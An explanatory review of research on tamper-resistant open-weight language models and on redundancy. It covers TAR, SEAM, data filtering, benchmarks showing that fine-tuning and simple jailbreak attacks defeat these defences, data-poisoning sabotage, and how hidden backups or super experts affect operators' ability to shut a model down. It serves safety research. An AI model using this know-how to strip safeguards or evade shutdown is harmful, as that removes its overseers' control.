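TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated attacks before release. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes the method. In each round, the training program simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures whether the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers or to refuse. It then adjusts the original weights so that the model will still be more likely to refuse after such an attack. A second part of the objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original.

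Kuo and colleagues trained TAR models against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps each. A real attacker can take thousands of steps, so the method works only if resistance to short attacks carries over to long ones. Zloczower and colleagues cite an earlier replication in which small changes, such as a new random seed or a different training schedule, overturned conclusions from TAR's original tests.

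Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers had released. TAR lowered the harmfulness score after the worst attack from 0.88 to about 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1. But even before any attack, it had cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, from about 45% to 18%, a loss few developers would accept for such a small gain in safety. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

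### From MimosaNet to SEAM

The idea of making a network fragile on purpose is older than these safeguards. In *MimosaNet*, Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth (2019) wanted to stop thieves from slightly changing a stolen network's weights to disguise it. They added neurons to a finished network without changing its answers. Some of them formed pairs with large outputs that cancelled exactly. For example, outputs of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000 add up to zero, but changing one by 0.01% shifts the sum by 100.

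The original network recognised 98.4% of handwritten digits and lost at most 0.2 percentage points when the researchers changed its weights randomly by 5%. The fragile version's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, after random changes of less than 1%. Further training also broke it, even when it used the original training data, so an honest user couldn't have adapted the network to a new task.

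SEAM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2025, is meant to break a language model only when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. It does this by linking two gradients, one for the model's error on harmful answers and the other for its error on ordinary ones. SEAM's training minimises

loss = unlearning + α × refusal + β × cos(g_harmful, g_ordinary)

The last term measures the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so minimising it turns them towards opposite directions. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient. Suppose a model has two weights and its gradients are (2, 1) for harmful answers and (−2, −1) for ordinary ones. A small harmful training step might subtract (0.2, 0.1) from the weights. This lowers the error on harmful answers by approximately 0.5 and raises the error on ordinary answers by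 approximately the same amount.

The unlearning term makes the model worse at producing harmful answers before release, so an attacker needs more steps to restore that ability, and each step damages the model further. The refusal term trains the model to decline harmful requests and also helps preserve its ordinary abilities. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01. When they left out the gradient term, attacks no longer damaged the model's general abilities, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse.

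They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. In the table, harmfulness is an automated score from 0 to 100, and ability is average accuracy on four general tests. Before the attacks, both versions scored about 5 for harmfulness and 51% for ability.

| Learning rate of the attack | Original: harmfulness | Original: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
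|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

The original model becomes harmful and keeps its abilities. The SEAM model continues to refuse under weak attacks. Under strong ones, its performance falls to roughly the level of guessing, and it writes strings of disconnected words. Training more slowly for longer didn't prevent the collapse. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the model kept most of its ability for 2,500 steps but had collapsed by step 50,000.

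The protection reduces ability more in some newer models. Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's ability by less than one percentage point, but it lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's from 61.5% to 55.2%. Wang and colleagues did not test very large models.

They also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes. This used 50 times as much compute as the attack and raised the model's ability from 24.5% to only 25.8% at best. However, an attacker has little reason to repair the damaged copy, because they have lost only one training run and can try a different attack on the file they originally downloaded.

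### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that only refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model that had never learned such knowledge would be harder to misuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without.

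The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the main training documents. In a milder version, used for the last stage of training, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

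The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The other safeguards in the study, including Circuit Breaker, alter a model after it has acquired the knowledge, and they withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

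When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the missing knowledge in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Circuit Breaker blocked this, so the two methods work well together. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A model connected to a search engine might find such a passage by itself.

Filtering also has a narrower use than refusal training. Casper and colleagues conclude that it seems to work for whole areas of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Developers must also choose what to leave out before training, so filtering can't protect a model that has already been trained.

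In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the claim that missing knowledge makes these models resistant. They fine-tuned two of the *Deep Ignorance* models for 293 steps on questions about hazardous biology. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on its training questions and the filtered one 58.5%. They then made a change to the filtered model's weights that took little compute and left its answers the same. With this change, it reached 69.3%.

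A similar change in the other direction made the unfiltered model learn more slowly. After fine-tuning, it answered 42.7% of new questions correctly, down from 60.0% without the change and below the filtered model's 45.3%. So at least part of the gap between the models comes from how their weights are arranged, which affects how quickly they learn.

The paper goes too far when it calls the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* simply an artefact of this arrangement. The comparison covers only three runs per condition and 293 steps, while the original attacks ran for up to 10,000. Even after the change that sped up its learning, the filtered model answered only 54.0% of new questions correctly, six percentage points below the unfiltered model.

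Rosati and colleagues prove that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in one step. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by a weight a, and the right answer is always x. If a is 0, every output is 0 and contains no information about x, but one training step can change a to 1. Showing that a model has no information about a task at release therefore can't guarantee that it will be slow to learn the task.

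### Independent tests of the safeguards

Hossain and colleagues released *TamperBench* in February 2026 to compare safeguards under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Eight of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered its activations while it was running. For each attack on each model, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

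Against every model, at least one attack worked well, producing a harmfulness score above 0.74. In a smaller test, larger models were no safer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

The researchers also built seven defences into three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the models' ability. Two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 38% and 46% to below 10%, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore help a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and can limit the data and the number of steps.

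*TamperBench* did not test SEAM, but it tested SDD, another defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy a model's abilities. On the two instruction-trained models, SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended models' scores, even though attacks counted only if they preserved the model's abilities.

Zloczower and colleagues tested how well defences hold up when an attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model for three passes over the same 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

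One defence, VAA, kept the model Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started at only 42.5% on general tests, compared with 66.4% without the defence. Each run used only one random seed. The six defences did not include TAR or SEAM, but they did include CTRAP, a close relative of SEAM. According to *Token Buncher* (2025), CTRAP should make a model produce fixed, meaningless tokens after harmful fine-tuning. On Zephyr, harmfulness instead rose from 0.03 to 0.52, while ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%, a loss that an attacker would probably accept.

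SEAM and TAR have a different weakness. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues attacked both with two simple, well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, the best attack raised the success rate against a SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2% to 73%. On another, it raised the rate from 0% to 96%, close to the undefended model's 99%. Only harmful fine-tuning triggers SEAM's collapse, so these attacks don't set it off.

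TAR did better, with the attack's success rate rising from 5% to 28% on the first set. But the paper's results for TAR are inconsistent, with rates of both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack on a third set. A request also counts as answered if any of up to 96 variations of the attack succeeded, so the rates overstate what a single attempt would achieve. Ten variations chosen in advance still achieved about 85% of the full effect on average.

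Wang and colleagues had found the same kind of gap in their own tests. An attack that edits the weights directly succeeded at least 98% of the time, with or without SEAM. Further training on more varied refusals cut the success rate to 36%. Designers can therefore improve a defence once they know about an attack, but they have to release the model before attackers choose their methods.

### What an attack costs

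Designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples or steps. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues estimated that the best methods resist only several hundred steps when outside researchers test them. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Zloczower and colleagues note that most attackers who can afford 100 attempts at improving an attack could also afford 1,000.

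The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 cards. If each card cost $3 an hour to rent, the bill would be about $100. Those attacks used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in the model's original training. The filtered models might have resisted for longer, since the test ended there, but the result falls far short of showing that an attack would cost as much as full retraining.

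An attacker who wants to teach a model knowledge it lacks needs accurate text on the subject as well as computing power. Finding that text may be the bigger obstacle, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle it is. It matters less when the model already has the knowledge and the attacker only needs to stop it from refusing.

### Honest fine-tuning and compression

A model that breaks under harmful training would be of limited use if it also broke when honest users adapted it. In the published tests, SEAM mostly avoids this. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B and the SEAM version on four ordinary tasks:

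| Task | Original | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Sorting news stories by topic | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Following general instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |

A harder test used 2,000 requests that sound alarming but are harmless, since these look more like the data that should trigger the collapse. The SEAM model's general ability rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%. Its refusal rate fell from 16% to 8% on harmless requests and remained at 98% on unsafe ones. These results are encouraging, but some legitimate data is harder to tell apart from harmful data. For example, a laboratory might train a model to detect poisons using detailed descriptions of them, and the gradient from that data could resemble a harmful one.

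Compression also changes the weights, but it rounds each one up or down and isn't designed to improve harmful answers. SEAM's trap depends on the direction the weights move, so rounding alone probably wouldn't set it off. But rounding might weaken the trap by changing the angle between the gradients. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet studied compression and pruning as attacks on tamper-resistant models.

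MimosaNet would almost certainly fail if its weights were converted to the 16-bit FP16 format. The conversion can change a weight by up to one part in 2,000, several thousand times the level of random change at which the model's accuracy began to fall, about one part in ten million. A stray bit flip in memory could also upset the balance between two large outputs. Making a model fragile to any change protects it against tampering but also makes ordinary use risky.

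### Setting off the collapse as sabotage

Someone who can change a model's weights can destroy the model without SEAM. A more plausible saboteur can only influence the data an honest company uses for fine-tuning, and might add harmful examples in the hope that the company's copy will collapse.

The closest evidence suggests that a small amount of harmful data wouldn't be enough to degrade a SEAM model. Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data for Llama-2-7B to see whether this would get around SEAM. Even when 20% of the data was harmful, the SEAM model's ability stayed almost the same, at 50.8%, and its harmfulness score rose only to 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. With purely harmful data at the same learning rate, the SEAM model's ability fell to 42.7%.

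A saboteur would therefore probably need to replace much more of the data, which the company would be more likely to notice. A higher learning rate might cause a collapse with fewer harmful examples, but the company normally sets that rate. The experiment used ordinary harmful examples rather than ones designed to do maximum damage, so it doesn't show how well SEAM would withstand a saboteur.

If the collapse did happen, the company could go back to the released model and train it again on clean data. It would lose the training run and the time spent finding the cause, but other copies would be unaffected. The damage would be worse if the company replaced a working model without testing the new one or keeping a backup.

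SEAM's developer can't use the collapse as an off switch either, because a copy keeps working unless the person holding it trains it on harmful data.

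## How width, size and redundancy change the weak points

Unlike SEAM, which deliberately gives a model a weak point, redundancy removes weak points. If any one of four independent paths through a network can produce a behaviour, and each path fails 1% of the time, all four fail together once in 100 million runs. But if a shared cause disables all four paths once in every 10,000 runs, the behaviour fails about that often, and adding a fifth path with the same vulnerability would make almost no difference.

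An attacker who knows the four paths doesn't need them to fail together by chance, but does have to cut them all. An operator who wants to use the paths as an off switch must also cut all four, because cutting only three leaves the behaviour intact.

### Wider networks under random faults

Large models have more neurons in each layer than small ones, but an extra neuron provides redundancy only if it can do the job of one that fails. Each extra weight is also one more place where a fault can occur.

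In *From Arithmetic to Logic* (March 2026), Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues compared small networks with a single hidden layer of 64 to 1,024 neurons. They simulated memory faults by giving every stored bit the same chance of flipping. When that chance was one in 100,000, the 1,024-neuron network lost nearly 40% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, while the 64-neuron network stayed accurate.

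Bacellar and colleagues explain this by the way errors accumulate. A neuron adds up n products of inputs and weights. Some of the errors in these products are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and their expected squared total grows in proportion to n. But flips also push weights in a consistent direction on average. These errors add up instead of cancelling, so their squared total grows with n²:

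expected squared error = A × n + B × n²

Doubling n doubles the first part and quadruples the second. The paper treats the experiment as confirmation of the n² part, but that part should be tiny at this fault rate. By the paper's formulas, it is at most roughly n × p times the first part, where p is the chance that a bit flips. With 1,024 inputs and a p of one in 100,000, that is about 1% of the first part.

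A simpler explanation is that the wider network has more bits to damage. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and ten possible digits, the 64-neuron network has about 51,000 parameters and the 1,024-neuron network about 814,000. The most harmful flips hit a parameter's top exponent bit. At this fault rate, the smaller network would average 0.5 such flips per trial and have none in about 60% of trials. The larger one would average about eight and almost always have at least one.

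These networks were very small and did a simple task, and the flips were independent, whereas real faults can hit a whole row of memory. We therefore can't use the result to predict how a large language model would behave. It does show that extra width can make a network more fragile if training doesn't favor using the extra neurons as backups.

The same study found that building networks from small lookup tables instead of weights protects them more effectively. A table with six binary inputs stores 64 answers, so one flipped bit changes the output for only one of the 64 input patterns. These networks lost only about 2% accuracy with 10% of their bits flipped, while conventional networks dropped to chance accuracy with 1% flipped. However, nobody has shown that lookup tables alone can replace a large transformer.

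### Models trained with faults

Training can favor networks that develop backups. In October 2026, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang reported in *Fault-tolerant foundation models* that they had trained thousands of language models, with between 7.9 million and 930 million parameters, on simulated faulty hardware. The experiments took 40,000 GPU hours.

The researchers wanted to know whether language models could run on chips that save energy by using a lower voltage, which causes more mistakes. They simulated a chip that detects its arithmetic errors and discards the affected results. To do this, they dropped random blocks of four numbers from the calculations in the attention and feed-forward halves of each layer. Each block had a probability p of being dropped, which ranged from 0 to 20% across experiments. The simulation chose new blocks for every piece of text, so a model could not learn to work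 around a fixed set of faults.

Researchers describe how a model's error falls with size and training by a formula called a scaling law. McCourt and colleagues found that models trained with faults follow a law with one extra term:

error = E + exp(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²) + exp(β₀ − β₁d)

Here n is the natural logarithm of the number of parameters divided by 40 million, and d is the same for the number of training tokens. E is the lowest error that any model could reach. The middle part is the error that a larger model would avoid, and the last part is the error that more training text would avoid. The extra term, α₂n², is zero for models trained without faults and larger for models trained with more faults.

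An example with invented numbers shows how the term makes extra size proportionally more beneficial as the model grows. Without faults, α₁ is 0.3 and α₂ is zero, so every tenfold increase in size halves the middle part of the error. Faults reduce α₁ to 0.25 and raise α₂ to 0.02. Growing from 40 million to 400 million parameters then cuts the middle part by 49%, and growing to 4 billion cuts what remains of it by 59%.

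McCourt and colleagues express the cost of faults as useful capacity. If a model with 100 million parameters and faults performs as well as a fault-free model with 60 million, its useful capacity is 60%. For models with unlimited training data, the scaling law gives

ln(useful capacity) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

within the range of sizes tested. This curve falls at first, reaches a minimum and then rises. With the invented numbers above, the minimum comes at about 140 million parameters. In the real experiments too, useful capacity fell with size and then recovered. The recovery does not depend on the exact formula, because it also appears in the raw results once the researchers subtract the effect of limited training data. A law without the extra term fits the faulty models badly.

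A model with this tolerance needs more training text to reach the same performance, and the extra amount grows with p and with the length of training.

McCourt and colleagues take the recovery as a strong sign that their models learned something like a "good" error-correcting code, which spreads information so that the overhead stays a fixed fraction at any size. With simple repetition, protecting a larger calculation equally well takes more copies of each part, so the useful fraction shrinks towards zero as the model grows. The researchers conjecture that useful capacity instead stays above some fixed level however large a model becomes, provided faults are rare enough.

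They have not proved this, and their formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would eventually make a faulty model better than a perfect one. The outcome depends on whether faults raise E, the lowest reachable error. If they raise it even slightly, an enormous faulty model would never do better than a fault-free model of some fixed size, and its useful capacity would fall towards zero. The experiments were too small to show whether faults raise E. The researchers estimate that extending them to about 100 billion parameters would take 100 million hours on graphics cards, similar to the total used to train Llama 3 405B.

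### Models trained without faults

McCourt and colleagues also trained a 50-million-parameter model without faults and then ran it on the simulated faulty hardware. Its performance dropped quickly as p rose from zero. With enough faults, models trained on more text did worse than those trained on less.

The faults made predictions less certain, spreading probability over more tokens. Software can correct this by rescaling the scores before turning them into probabilities. But the faults also changed the order of the scores, which rescaling can't fix. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

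The researchers suggest that super weights explain the fragility, since a random fault that hits one can ruin the output. This fits the earlier ablation results, but the researchers did not check whether training with faults had removed the super weights.

### Why random faults are an easier test than an attack

All these faults were random rather than chosen for the damage they would do. Suppose p is 1% and a behaviour depends on four particular blocks of numbers. Training would drop all four together in only one text in 100 million, so it would almost never prepare the model for losing the combination an attacker would choose. Training would also almost never remove a whole neuron, because the simulated faults hit a neuron's connections to different coordinates of the residual stream independently.

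An attacker would also have options that the simulation didn't test. The simulation put no faults in the embeddings, normalisation or final scoring, and it only removed values, whereas flipping a bit in memory can insert a huge one.

Training with random faults might still help against deliberate sabotage, if it discourages a model from relying on any single weight. McCourt and colleagues have released their trained models, so other researchers could test this by removing the most important weights and neurons from models trained with and without faults. Methods that spread refusal across neurons or directions already remove parts of the model during training, but they choose which parts to remove instead of picking them at random.

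### Self-repair

Models can also compensate for damage without being trained to. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model while it completed factual statements. When one layer was disabled, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

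Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn this compensation from dropout, but DeepMind had trained this model without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in many later layers of several models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair after a component is removed is often a later component following the same rule as before. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later component always subtracts 40% of whatever the earlier one adds. Together they add 6. Removing the earlier component therefore lowers the score by 6 instead of 10, which can look like repair, because the later one has nothing left to subtract. Ahmad and colleagues call the later component a counterweight.

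To tell counterweights from backups, the researchers changed a signal gradually instead of deleting it. A backup should do little until the signal is nearly gone, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true, and 68 of 81 components responded roughly in proportion. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The researchers had selected components connected to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

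Counterweights offer limited protection because they can restore only as much as they were subtracting. In each of the four models, reversing the signal in one or two neurons removed more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured compensation in six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order, in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026). The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

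The researchers removed some of the attention heads that retrieve the right name. They set the damage so that the gap between the two names' scores would shrink by 0.5 if nothing else changed, which would reduce the odds in favour of "Mary" by about 40%. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network slightly more than made up for the damage. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 reduction remained.

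Much of the difference comes from counterweights, heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to choose. They reduced the gap by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so they could restore more of it in the smallest model by lowering the score less. Other attention heads also compensated less in the largest model. In a separate test with slightly more damage, they offset about 80% of the remaining loss in the smallest model and 9% in the largest.

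Compressing the heads instead of removing them gave a similar pattern, so compression that is harmless in a small model may harm a large one. But the main comparison covers only one narrow task and one kind of attention head. DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter model recovered far more after losing parts of its attention, so size alone evidently doesn't determine how much a model can recover, although McGrath and colleagues used different prompts and measured recovery differently.

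### Backups that ordinary tests miss

A backup may look unimportant while the main component works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified eight backup attention heads. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one from the intact model placed a backup above another head 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

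Someone who removes parts one by one and watches for gradual decline may get no warning before a sudden collapse, as with the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B.

Compression can produce the same kind of cliff. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, stored the weights of DeepSeek-V2-Lite with fewer and fewer bits and measured average accuracy on nine tests:

| Bits per weight | Accuracy |
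|---|---|
| 16 | 67.2% |
| 4 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 63.1% |
| 2 | 41.1% |

Removing three quarters of the bits lowered the score by half a percentage point. Going from three bits to two lowered it by 22 points, leaving it close to the score expected from guessing, about 40.5%.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models now use a design that seems to have redundancy built in. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward half of most layers with many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only a few of them:

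output = Σ (router weight for expert i) × (output of expert i)

A mixture-of-experts layer adds up the outputs of only the experts chosen for each token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, has 64 routed experts in most layers and uses six of them for each token, along with two shared experts that process every token. The model can therefore store a lot of knowledge without using all of its weights for every token.

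If an expert fails, the router can send its tokens to other experts. Developers also train routers to spread work fairly evenly, so no expert should become indispensable. Removing a few experts at random does almost no harm.

But some experts are indispensable. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, July 2025) identified a few in every model it examined. The table shows average scores with all experts active, with these "super experts" disabled, and with the same number of randomly chosen experts disabled. The first three rows cover nine ordinary tests, and the last two cover five harder tests that require long reasoning.

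| Model | Super experts | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% | 43.9% | 60.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% | 49.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4% | 4.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% |

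The comparison for DeepSeek-R1 is less fair than the others because five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token. Losing them should do more harm than losing experts that process only a few tokens.

DeepSeek-R1's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, even though it could no longer solve any of the competition mathematics problems. When Su and colleagues gave it other mathematics problems, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. By contrast, OLMo-7B had very high perplexity after losing its super weights but still answered many multiple-choice questions correctly. An operator who checked only one of these measures could wrongly conclude that a shutdown had worked or that it had failed.

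Super experts matter because they produce the massive activations that attention sinks depend on. In Qwen3, the router sends the first token of nearly every text to the same few super experts, while it distributes other tokens more evenly. Balancing the overall workload therefore doesn't prevent the model from depending on these few. Disabling the super experts reduced attention to the sink by about 90% in most layers. Further training to follow instructions did not change which experts were critical.

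### Removing hundreds of experts or just two

Ali and colleagues confirmed that DeepSeek-V2-Lite has super experts. Disabling the two that Su and colleagues had found lowered performance by 8.9 percentage points more than disabling two random ones. Removing half of the model's 1,664 routed experts with a careful pruning method lowered it by only 6 points. The model has a lot of redundancy, but its other experts don't make up for the loss of those two.

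Removing the more important of the two experts also explains why a simpler pruning method failed. That method removed the experts the router used least often, including this one, and accuracy fell to about 55%, compared with 61% for the careful method. Also keeping that one expert recovered 83% to 91% of the difference. But disabling it alone in the otherwise intact model barely changed perplexity, which was 9.76, compared with 9.45 when a random expert was disabled.

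Even careful pruning can do harm that multiple-choice scores don't reveal. Ali and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts in each of three models and replaced each with its average output. The pruned models kept 92% to 97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but only 5% to 65% of their scores on school mathematics and at most 17% on writing code.

The other two models, OLMoE and Moonlight, appeared to have no super experts. A search found one candidate in OLMoE, but removing it had almost no effect. Moonlight has the same number and arrangement of experts as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the layout alone doesn't produce super experts.

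### Single weights inside the experts

An expert contains millions of weights, so removing one disables far more of the model than removing a single super weight. But removing single weights was enough to make Qwen3 collapse, though not the other three mixture-of-experts models that Wesel tested. Qwen3's three super weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Removing those experts disables about 0.05% of the model's weights, while removing the three super weights disables about one in 10 billion.

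Wesel suggests that the difference comes from how developers balance the router's workload. Qwen3's developers balanced it over a large collection of texts instead of within each small batch, which lets experts specialise more and may leave them with fewer substitutes. Testing this would require training large models both ways, which Wesel did not do. The explanation would also have to account for the super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral.

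The sample was small, and Wesel generated the example texts at a temperature of 2.0, which makes output much more random than usual. The two studies' findings also differ on how the damaged Qwen3 fails. Su and colleagues found that it kept writing until it reached the limit and concluded that super experts help a model stop at the right point. Wesel's damaged model often ended its message immediately. The studies removed different amounts and used different prompts and settings, so both observations may be correct, but neither supports a simple account of what these weights do.

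### Redundancy and off switches

Redundancy makes a function harder for anyone to disable. If a model could keep writing after losing any few hundred neurons, an attacker with a handful of bit flips would have less chance of ruining it, but an operator could no longer stop it by deleting one weight. Hidden backups are a particular problem for the operator, because a shutdown has to disable every path to every dangerous ability. An attacker can often do less, since spoiling the model's arithmetic may be enough for sabotage.

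Redundancy inside a network prevents shutdown by a small edit, but an operator with write access can still shut the network down by setting every weight to zero. Redundancy therefore most hinders someone who can make only a few changes. When a model runs on its owner's computers, that person is more likely to be an attacker than the owner.

A developer can also avoid the conflict by keeping the switch separate from the functions that have backups. For example, a model could have many redundant paths for producing text but multiply all its final scores by a single gate. The gate would be 1 in normal use, and setting it to 0 would make every token equally likely, so the output would be random. The backups would protect the model from damage earlier in the network, but none of them could bypass the gate. Khan's lock on the final activations works in a similar way.

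The gate would then be a single point of failure itself. A fault that changed it from 1 to 0 would stop the model by accident. Engineers often deal with this by using three switches and acting only when at least two agree. If each switch goes off by mistake 1% of the time, and they fail independently, the chance of an accidental shutdown is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. If each also misses 1% of genuine commands, the chance that a real shutdown fails is the same. Voting therefore reduces both kinds of accident, but it does little against an attacker who can reach two of the switches. It does nothing about a person with an editable copy, who can remove all three and keep every redundant path that makes the model hard to break.
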